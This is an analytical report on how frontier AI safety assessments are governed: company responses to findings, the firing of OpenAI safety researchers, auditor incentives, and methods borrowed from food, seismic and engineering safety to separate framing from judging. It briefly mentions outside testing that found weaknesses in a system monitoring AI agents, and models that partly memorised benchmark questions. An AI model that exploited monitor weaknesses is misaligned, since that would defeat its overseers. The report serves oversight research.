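| Possible safety hazards in an identifiable model or developer | 211 |
| Of those, findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings with no specific, proportionate public response from the company | 154 |

Companies publicly documented a suitable response to only 25 of the 179 most serious findings, or 14%. A response counted only if the company described a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly connected it with the finding. Governments and other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 hazards in some way, but only one case led to binding action.

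The study can't show that companies ignored the other 154 findings. A company might fix a problem without announcing it, perhaps for good security reasons, or announce the fix without crediting whoever found the problem. The 14% therefore measures how often the public can see that a finding mattered, and the true rate of response is probably higher. Casper and colleagues also had to decide for themselves which findings were serious and which responses were proportionate.

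A public response doesn't always settle the matter either. In 2026, METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found weaknesses. OpenAI said it had repaired the ones that affected the live system, but according to Bot Mutiny, METR hadn't verified the repairs. Casper and colleagues would expect someone to check such repairs in aviation or medicine, and they recommend formal rules for responding to findings and following them up.

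### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators learn a great deal from a developer's staff. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised the question of how freely staff can talk to them.

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

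The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The researchers wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what information the researchers shared and what rules applied to it. A company can legitimately punish someone for mishandling secrets, even if they were shared with an evaluator. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, another employee who has heard only that a colleague lost a job after talking to METR may decide to say less to METR.

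In the assessments that OpenAI agreed to five weeks later, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

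These terms protect OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, and they let readers know when the company has refused to confirm something. But an employee who wants to report a problem depends on the company confirming it or Apollo finding separate evidence. Clear written rules on what staff may tell evaluators, agreed before the work begins, would protect both the employees and the company's secrets.

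### Who else could do the judging

People have proposed several ways to make outside checks less dependent on invitations. The proposals differ in who would pay the evaluator and what the evaluator would lose by wrongly declaring a model safe.

| Proposal | Who would pay | What a wrong verdict would cost the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Graded audits | Usually the developer | Reputation, and possibly damages |
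| Licensed verification organisations | The developer | Possibly its licence |
| Insurers | The developer, through premiums | Claims, up to the limit of the policy |
| Government testers | Taxpayers | Public and political trust |

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. The lowest is a time-limited audit of a system, and the highest involves continuous checks that should work even if a developer is trying to deceive the auditor. The levels would help readers who are now told only that a model has had "external testing", which could mean a week with a chatbot or three months inside the company. But they don't stop a developer from choosing a lenient auditor. Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, runs a nonprofit set up to promote frontier AI auditing, so he has a professional stake in its adoption.

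Under the second proposal, a government would license private organisations to verify that developers meet safety goals. Kalkar and colleagues studied how such bodies might work. The nonprofit Fathom has campaigned for them, and a California bill introduced in 2025, SB 813, would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. That protection could persuade developers to take part voluntarily, but it would also give them a reason to look for the verifier most likely to certify them. The government would need to check the verifiers' work, as the engineering colleges did with auditors in Gujarat.

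Insurers have a better incentive in one respect, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. The AI Underwriting Company, a start-up, has developed a standard for AI agents alongside its insurance, so it stands to gain if businesses decide they need either. Bak-Coleman notes that one of its founders, Rajiv Dattani, also sits on METR's board. Insurance is better suited to harms that are common enough to price, such as a customer-service agent giving bad advice, than to catastrophes. An insurer whose payout is capped at $50 million has no more financial reason to prevent a $50 billion loss than a $50 million one, and it may not survive to pay for either.

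Governments can test models without taking a company's money, and they can use classified knowledge that private evaluators lack. But they want their national AI companies to succeed, and their armed forces and intelligence agencies may be customers. Governments that rely on voluntary agreements need a company's cooperation as much as METR does. Government and private evaluators aren't entirely separate either, since Britain's AI Security Institute helps fund METR.

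Unlike a voluntary agreement, the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a model to evaluate it. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), draft rules would extend this power to cover the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the computers that run it and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The institute, which campaigns for stricter regulation of AI, welcomed the draft because some dangers don't show up when testers can only send a model questions and read its answers.

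Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. They can skip this if the model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe, or if they search properly and can't find a qualified evaluator. Signing is voluntary, but it is one way for a company to show that it is complying with the AI Act. The code is also open to interpretation on how much access an outside evaluator needs.

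Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law in the US to require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Developers will no longer be able to avoid outside scrutiny by not inviting evaluators. But they will hire the auditors themselves, as factories in Gujarat did before the reform, so an auditor that wants to be rehired will still have a reason to please its client.

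## Practices that separate framing from judging

Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor, which changes who judges a model but not necessarily who chooses the questions. Food regulators, earthquake specialists and engineers have worked on similar problems for decades, and a single company could adopt some of their methods without waiting for a law. Most of these methods prevent one source of bias but not the others.

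### Three groups for one question

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) sometimes needs numbers that nobody has measured, such as how much a newly found bacterium multiplies in food on its way to the consumer. EFSA's *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014) divides the job of getting such numbers from experts among three groups:

- The **Working Group** defines the problem, builds the risk model and decides which numbers need expert judgment.
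- The **Steering Group** writes the questions and chooses the experts and the method.
- The **Elicitation Group** puts the questions to the experts and records the answers.

The results then go back to the Working Group. EFSA uses a separate Steering Group so that the Working Group can evaluate the answers more independently than if it had run the exercise itself.

A group that concentrates on wording also helps prevent misunderstandings. In EFSA's invented example, the risk model needs a growth rate, but the people who handle the food are more used to thinking about contamination levels. The Steering Group therefore asks how contaminated a consignment would be on arrival if it had 100 bacterial units per gram at the border, and divides the answer by 100. It also records three wordings it rejected, including one about how many consignments spend at least six hours above 28°C. Anyone who doubts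 the result can see what else the group could have asked. An AI developer could publish its rejected questions with almost no effort.

The separation is looser than it looks, because EFSA lets the Steering Group be a subset of the Working Group if the right skills are there. Sahlin (2024), in *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, describes 12 courses that taught EFSA's methods and a lighter "semi-formal" method. An existing working group can use any of these methods itself. The Working Group also decides what goes into the risk model, so any hazard it forgets will be left out.

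EFSA admits that there is no compelling evidence for many choices about how to run an elicitation, so it relies on the judgment of experienced practitioners. It also accepts that the full procedure requires too many resources to use for every uncertain number. The Working Group first gives each number a rough best estimate, m, and a margin of error, s. It then runs the risk model with that number at m − s and at m + s, keeping all the others at their best estimates. The numbers that change the output most get the full procedure. A developer could use the same calculation to decide which assumptions in a safety case most need an outside panel.

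### Keeping advocates out of the verdict

In the 1980s, two large studies used expert judgment to estimate the earthquake hazard at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States, and their results differed significantly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and two other sponsors set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, or SSHAC, to find a more reliable process. The committee's rules date from 1997, and NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* revised them in 2018.

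| Role | Job | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Pays for the study and sets the deliverables | Stays out of the technical work |
| Resource expert | Presents data, including their weaknesses | Doesn't argue for a model |
| Proponent | Argues for a model and defends it | Has no say in how much weight it gets |
| Evaluator | Weighs the models and builds the final one | Must be impartial, even about their own work |
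| Review panel | Checks that the evaluators considered everything and justified their choices | Doesn't put its own view in place of theirs |

An evaluator who developed one of the models can act as its proponent for a session, as long as everyone knows about the change of role and the evaluator returns to being impartial afterward. NRC says that such evaluators have revealed weaknesses in their own models and sometimes proposed dropping them. A strict ban on conflicts of interest would have kept the group from learning this.

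The rules also hide some results from the people who judge them. A sponsor may already have picked a reactor design that can withstand a certain amount of shaking. If the evaluators saw hazard estimates halfway through, they might shift towards an answer that suits the design. NRC recommends showing them early results only as ratios to a baseline, so they can see which assumptions matter without seeing whether the plant would pass. A team measuring how much AI has sped up a company's research could choose its main method this way, before anyone knew whether the speedup was above or below a factor of 2.

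The review panel takes part from the beginning, because a serious flaw found at the end may force the team to repeat almost the whole study. The outsiders who examined DeepMind's safety case had no chance to give early feedback, since their review came out about a year after the safety case.

SSHAC separates arguing from judging better than it separates framing from judging. The evaluators build the model and also decide how much weight each part gets. The sponsor also appoints the project manager, who hires the other participants, so the reviewers still depend on money from an organisation that wants a licence.

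The evidence for the process comes mostly from two decades of experience. Nobody has run the same hazard study with and without these roles, and large earthquakes are too rare to show which studies were right. NRC also seems too optimistic in saying that the most effective remedy is to make experts aware of their biases. Keysar and Henly warned their speakers that the sentences were ambiguous, and the agents who valued a company knew their role had affected them, but both groups still underestimated the problem, so hiding the numbers is probably a better safeguard than a warning.

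The simplest SSHAC study, Level 1, needs about two evaluators and two reviewers. After the Fukushima disaster, American nuclear plants reassessed their earthquake hazard with Level 3 studies, which usually need at least five evaluators, four to seven reviewers, three workshops and several working meetings. Cost and time increase most between Levels 2 and 3.

### Distance on the organisation chart

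Engineering standards often specify how independent the judge must be from the work. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, accepts an independent person as the assessor for the least demanding safety functions but calls for an independent organisation for the most demanding. For functions in between, a new or complex design is a reason to choose the more independent assessor, and frontier AI models are both new and complex.

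ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for road vehicles, defines four levels of reviewer independence. At I0 and I1, the reviewer only has to be a different person from the author. At I2, the reviewer must come from outside the author's team, and at I3, from outside the author's department.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, argues in *Independence and Safety* that these levels assume a well-run company. He imagines an assessor whose boss, the head of engineering, will get a huge bonus if the vehicle launches on time and will fire an assessor who refuses to approve it. Moving the assessor to another department may not help if everyone up to the chief executive also needs the vehicle to launch on time. An assessor whose share options would become worthless after a delay faces similar pressure, even if no manager ever mentions it.

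Koopman's definition requires reviewers to be technically competent and to have "no substantive incentives to stating a particular outcome". Competence matters because a company that wants approval can appoint an honest reviewer who doesn't know enough to object. METR is not part of Anthropic, so it would easily pass a test based only on organisational separation. It does less well on Koopman's test because it wants Anthropic to invite it back.

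UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles and similar products, comes closer to what Koopman wants. Reviewers must disclose possible conflicts of interest and show why they are competent, and they can't have worked on the design. For life-critical systems, an outside body must also accredit their independence. A consultant who helps a company prepare for an assessment can't also carry it out.

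Koopman also asks what happens after a negative assessment, which some companies treat as a veto and others as advice. If a release needs a positive assessment, managers facing a deadline have a reason to fix the problems the assessor finds. But they also have a stronger reason to pressure the assessor, so the value of a veto depends on how independent the assessor is.

All these standards deal with the judge. A reviewer from another organisation can still approve an answer to the wrong question.

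### Adding framers

The most direct way to find missing questions is to have several people write questions separately. The study by Landy and colleagues showed that competent teams can test the same claim in very different ways, though it doesn't show how many more dangers a second team would find in a safety assessment.

Each additional framer adds less coverage than the one before. In the simple model of an assessment given earlier, a third independent framer would raise coverage from 84% to about 94%. If each added framer instead finds only a quarter of what the others missed, the third raises coverage from 70% to about 78%. A developer would therefore do better to add one person from a different field than two more from the same team.

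Reviewers can get some of the same benefit by listing possible harms before they read the developer's list, as the six reviewers of DeepMind's safety case did. In the fault-tree experiments, people who started with an incomplete list found it hard to notice the gaps, which may explain why the order matters. But the DeepMind review had no comparison group. A simple test would have a random half of the reviewers read the developer's list first, then compare how many new harms each half found.

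Split-ballot wording can show that an answer depends on the phrasing, but it won't reveal a danger the question leaves out. Its main drawback is that it needs many people. A survey needs roughly 90 people per wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 30% and 50% agreement. Anthropic's survey of 16 staff would have had eight per wording. In a group that small, it makes more sense to ask a few people what they think the question means before sending it to everyone else.

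### Opponents who design the test together

In an adversarial collaboration, people with opposing views agree on a test in advance and run it together. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, used this method to study a famous question about an imaginary woman called Linda, who is bright, outspoken and concerned about social justice. People tend to think Linda is more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. This can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

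The psychologist Ralph Hertwig suspected that wording was partly to blame. When asked how many of 100 women like Linda are "bank tellers and active feminists", some people may count both groups together, as they would with "we invited friends and colleagues". He predicted that the error would disappear with a clearer phrase, "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement". Daniel Kahneman, who had helped discover the error, predicted that it would persist. Barbara Mellers acted as arbiter and collected the data.

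The two sides agreed on a first experiment, and each could then propose one more. Different students answered each version of the question. The experiments varied how many other categories, such as teachers, the students had to estimate.

| Average estimate, out of 100 women like Linda | One other category | No other category | Five other categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
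| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers "and are" feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

The first experiment favoured Kahneman, because Hertwig's phrase made no difference. Hertwig then proposed removing the other category, and the error disappeared with the new phrase. Kahneman thought people had become more analytical because they had nothing to compare. He proposed adding several categories, and the error came back. Each follow-up supported the view of the person who had suggested it, so either of them working alone could have published a convincing paper.

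The three still disagreed at the end, but they had learned that the result depended on a detail neither side had been arguing about. Later evidence somewhat favors Kahneman. According to FORRT's entry on *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, a 2021 replication found the error with the Linda story and no evidence that ambiguous wording explained it, though a second story from the original study showed no error.

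Mellers and colleagues also suggested rules for anyone who wants to try this. Each side should say beforehand what result would change its mind, and the arbiter should write the answer down so that nobody can misremember it later. The arbiter should also control the data, and be free to publish with only one side if the other refuses to cooperate. (They presented the method as new, then acknowledged in an *Erratum* that Edwin Locke and two other researchers had done something similar earlier.)

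The Forecasting Research Institute tried the method on AI risk in the spring of 2023 and published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. After weeks of discussion, neither group had moved much towards the other. The worried group's final median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

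The two sides had just had plenty of information and exposure to other views, so the journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that a lack of either didn't explain their disagreement. That seems right for these 22 people, but the institute had chosen them because they disagreed strongly. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) presents such work as a study of the limits of adversarial collaboration.

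The project was more useful for identifying what the two groups disagreed about. Participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. One of the best would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or one percentage point out of 20. The groups were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would do humanity severe harm within the next thousand years. The sceptics put the probability at 30% and the worried group at 40%. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about how soon AI could do severe harm, which a single survey question about 2100 would not have shown.

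For a safety assessment, a developer and a critic could agree on the test and on what each possible result would mean, even if they never agreed about the model. But they would need an arbiter they both trusted, and the developer could still choose a critic who was easy to please.

### Fixing the rule and hiding the result

A company that sets its threshold before a test can't move it afterwards without someone noticing. The best evidence that this matters comes from medicine, where Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) looked at large heart-disease trials funded by one American institute. They found a significant benefit in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000, when researchers began to register their main outcome in advance, and in only 2 of the 25 published later. Other things changed over the same period, but researchers have fewer ways to find a success when they can't choose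 their outcome after seeing the data.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI bodies, applies part of this idea to AI in *Best Practice*, a document for outside evaluators. Evaluators should decide what they are measuring, and why, before they run any tests. If they later change a prompt or a scoring rule, they should record the change, the reason for it and its effect. The document does not cover how to interpret the results, where a judge has the most freedom.

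A threshold set in advance may turn out to be bad, like Anthropic's unreachable upper threshold for help with biological weapons. A company should be able to correct such a mistake, but it should publish the result under both the old threshold and the new one.

Blind scoring hides from the judge anything that might create an expectation, such as which model wrote an answer or which result the company wants. The trials with blinded and unblinded assessors suggest that it works best where scoring takes judgment. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends using the same scoring rules and graders for every model, and checking automatic graders against human judgments on a sample of answers. These steps make comparisons fairer, but they don't blind the graders. Blinding is difficult when a model has a recognisable style, though a company can at least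 withhold the threshold from graders.

Hidden test sets keep developers from training on the questions. Hugh Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote new problems to match a popular public benchmark of school maths, and several models did noticeably worse on the new problems, which suggests they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models of the time showed little sign of memorisation. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in the questions, as happened with FrontierMath, so someone other than the author needs to check a hidden test before anyone uses it.

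Under these practices, a developer can still pick a friendly judge. Paying judges centrally and assigning them at random prevents this, and the Gujarat trial is strong evidence that these measures can work as part of a package of reforms. They require an authority that can make companies accept a judge they didn't choose.

### A panel that grades someone else's questions

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives framing and judging to different people. The institute chose 37 indicators in six areas, collected evidence on nine companies, and wrote the grading sheets and scales. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and decided how much each indicator should count within an area. The institute averaged their grades, and Anthropic received the highest, a C+.

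The panel makes it harder for the institute to favour a company, but the institute's choices still affect the grades. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, against building superintelligence. A company can manage risks well without doing either. These are only two of the ten indicators for information sharing, and the panel could give them little weight.

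The panel had less control over the six areas, which count equally towards the overall grade. One of them is existential safety, which covers how well a company is preparing for AI that could match or surpass people. The Future of Life Institute highlights this area because it considers planning for existential risk urgent. No company got more than a D+ in it. Without it, Anthropic's overall score would rise from 2.66 to about 2.9, a B−, and OpenAI's C would become a C+. Anthropic would still be first, so the ranking at the top is fairly robust, but a headline about how badly the whole industry is doing depends partly on what the institute decided to ask.

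There are good reasons to ask about existential safety, and the institute prints its indicators and evidence so readers can disagree. It also published a reviewer's complaint that the section on current harms was "not a fully representative assessment". However, it chose the panel and keeps individual grades confidential. Readers can't tell whether a C means that the experts agreed or that half gave a B and half a D. Publishing the spread of grades without names would show them.

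### When disclosure backfires

The easiest remedy is to let the same people frame the question and judge the answer, but disclose that they do both. AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, relies heavily on such disclosure. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore found that disclosing a conflict of interest can make things worse.

In one experiment, volunteers estimated the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar more closely sent the volunteers suggestions. Some advisers earned more if the volunteer's estimate was accurate, and others if it was high.

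| Adviser's incentive | Average suggestion |
|---|---|
| Accurate estimate | About $16 |
| High estimate, not disclosed | About $20 |
| High estimate, disclosed | About $24 |

Disclosing the conflict of interest made the biased advisers exaggerate more. They may have felt that misleading a warned listener was acceptable, or have raised their numbers to offset the discount they expected. The volunteers discounted the advice too little, so their estimates were less accurate than without disclosure.

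Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that people who heard about an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would have looked like an accusation. The pressure eased when someone else disclosed the conflict or when people could decide in private.

Disclosure can also discourage conflicts of interest. In other experiments, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to have a conflict, and more of them avoided one if they would have to disclose it. That is probably the best argument for making AI evaluators publish their ties. Readers of an evaluation are under no social pressure to accept it, but like the volunteers, they won't know how much to adjust the conclusion when they learn that a reviewer once had a job offer from the developer.

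### What separation costs

A judge who didn't write the question may misread it. One LEAP forecaster misunderstood a question about how the panel would vote, and a panel of judges could make the same kind of mistake with a test report. EFSA recommends regular communication between its groups for practical reasons, but a framer who explains a question after seeing the answers can steer the judge. It is safer for the framers to answer the judges' questions in writing before the results arrive and send every judge the same answers.

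Adding people also raises the chance of a leak. Suppose each person who sees a set of dangerous test questions has a 2% chance of revealing them. With five people, the chance of a leak is about 10%, and with 20 it is about 33%. (The 2% is invented, and real leaks may not be independent.) For questions about pathogens, a second framer with a security clearance may be worth the risk while an open call for ideas isn't. The second framer could also suggest dangers to test for without seeing the first one's questions.

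Separating framing from judging also takes time. EFSA's example allows four months for a project with one question. DeepMind expected its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro to cover the model's successors for about that long, so a full elicitation could be out of date as soon as it was finished. Under the SSHAC rules, when new evidence appears, a small Level 1 study checks whether the existing hazard assessment still holds, and the sponsor pays for a larger study only if it doesn't. AI developers could limit delays in a similar way by having outsiders help write the questions once or twice a year and using a small independent team to check before each release whether the questions still cover the main dangers.

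The practices differ a lot in how much evidence supports them, and hardly any of that evidence comes from AI safety assessments.

| Practice | Bias it mainly addresses | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate elicitation groups | Ambiguous questions, attachment to an expected answer | Weak: practitioners' experience | Staff time |
| Advocates with no say in the verdict | Judges who favour their own model | Weak: long experience, no controlled comparison | High for full studies |
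| Graded independence | Pressure from managers | Weak: mostly reasoning about incentives | Finding a competent outsider |
| Several framers | Missing questions | Strong that designs differ, untested for AI dangers | Duplicated work, leaks |
| Listing harms first | Missing questions | Moderate: fault-tree experiments and one review | Reviewers' time |
| Split-ballot wording | Ambiguous or leading questions | Strong | Large samples |
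| Adversarial collaboration | One side's choice of test | Mixed: a few cases, little change in views | Months of work, a trusted arbiter |
| Advance thresholds | Moving the threshold | Moderate: comparisons over time | The rule may fit badly |
| Blind scoring | Expectations | Strong for subjective scores, but the size varies | Hard to hide which model it is |
| Hidden tests | Training on the questions | Moderate | Outsiders can't spot errors |
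| Central payment and random assignment | Pleasing the client | Strong as part of a package, from one trial | Needs legal authority |
| Disclosure | Hidden conflicts | Mixed: can make advice worse | Cheap, but may reassure people wrongly |

### A staff survey with the jobs divided

Anthropic's survey of 16 colleagues shows how a company could combine several of these practices. Suppose another developer plans to ask 120 of its technical staff whether its new model has doubled the speed of its research.

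1. **The company sets the threshold.** It publishes a definition of "doubled", including the period it will use for comparison, and says what it will do if it can't rule the threshold out.
2. **Three people write the questions.** A company researcher, an outside evaluator and a survey specialist each write a draft without seeing the others'. They agree on two wordings and try them on a few staff, who explain in their own words what they think each one means.
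3. **The judges set the rule.** A panel that the company didn't choose decides before the survey that the threshold is ruled out only if, under both wordings, fewer than 25% of staff give a one-in-ten or higher chance that the model has crossed it.
4. **A survey firm collects the answers.** It picks the staff at random, gives each half one wording, lets people enter any percentage and keeps their names from the company. If it follows up on unclear answers, it also follows up on a random sample of clear ones, whichever way they point.
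5. **Company staff argue the case.** One group argues that the model is below the threshold and another that it is above. Neither has a vote.
6. **The judges publish the verdict.** They report the results for both wordings, any disagreement among themselves and anything the company asked them to leave out.

Suppose that 10 of the 60 people given the first wording (17%) and 18 of the 60 given the second (30%) put the chance at one in ten or higher. The combined figure is 23%. A company that had used only the first wording, or had combined the two afterwards, could have announced that the threshold was ruled out. The judges' rule uses the more worrying result, so it doesn't rule the threshold out. The difference between the wordings could be chance, and the rule will cause more false alarms, but the judges accepted that before anyone knew whom it would favor.

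The survey would take about 40 hours of staff time at 20 minutes per person, which is little compared with the cost of training a model. Recruiting the panel would take longer. METR's trial showed that programmers can badly misjudge their own speed, and this arrangement wouldn't make staff any better at judging theirs. Many staff will also own shares in the company, so the judges would need to see project records and test results as well.
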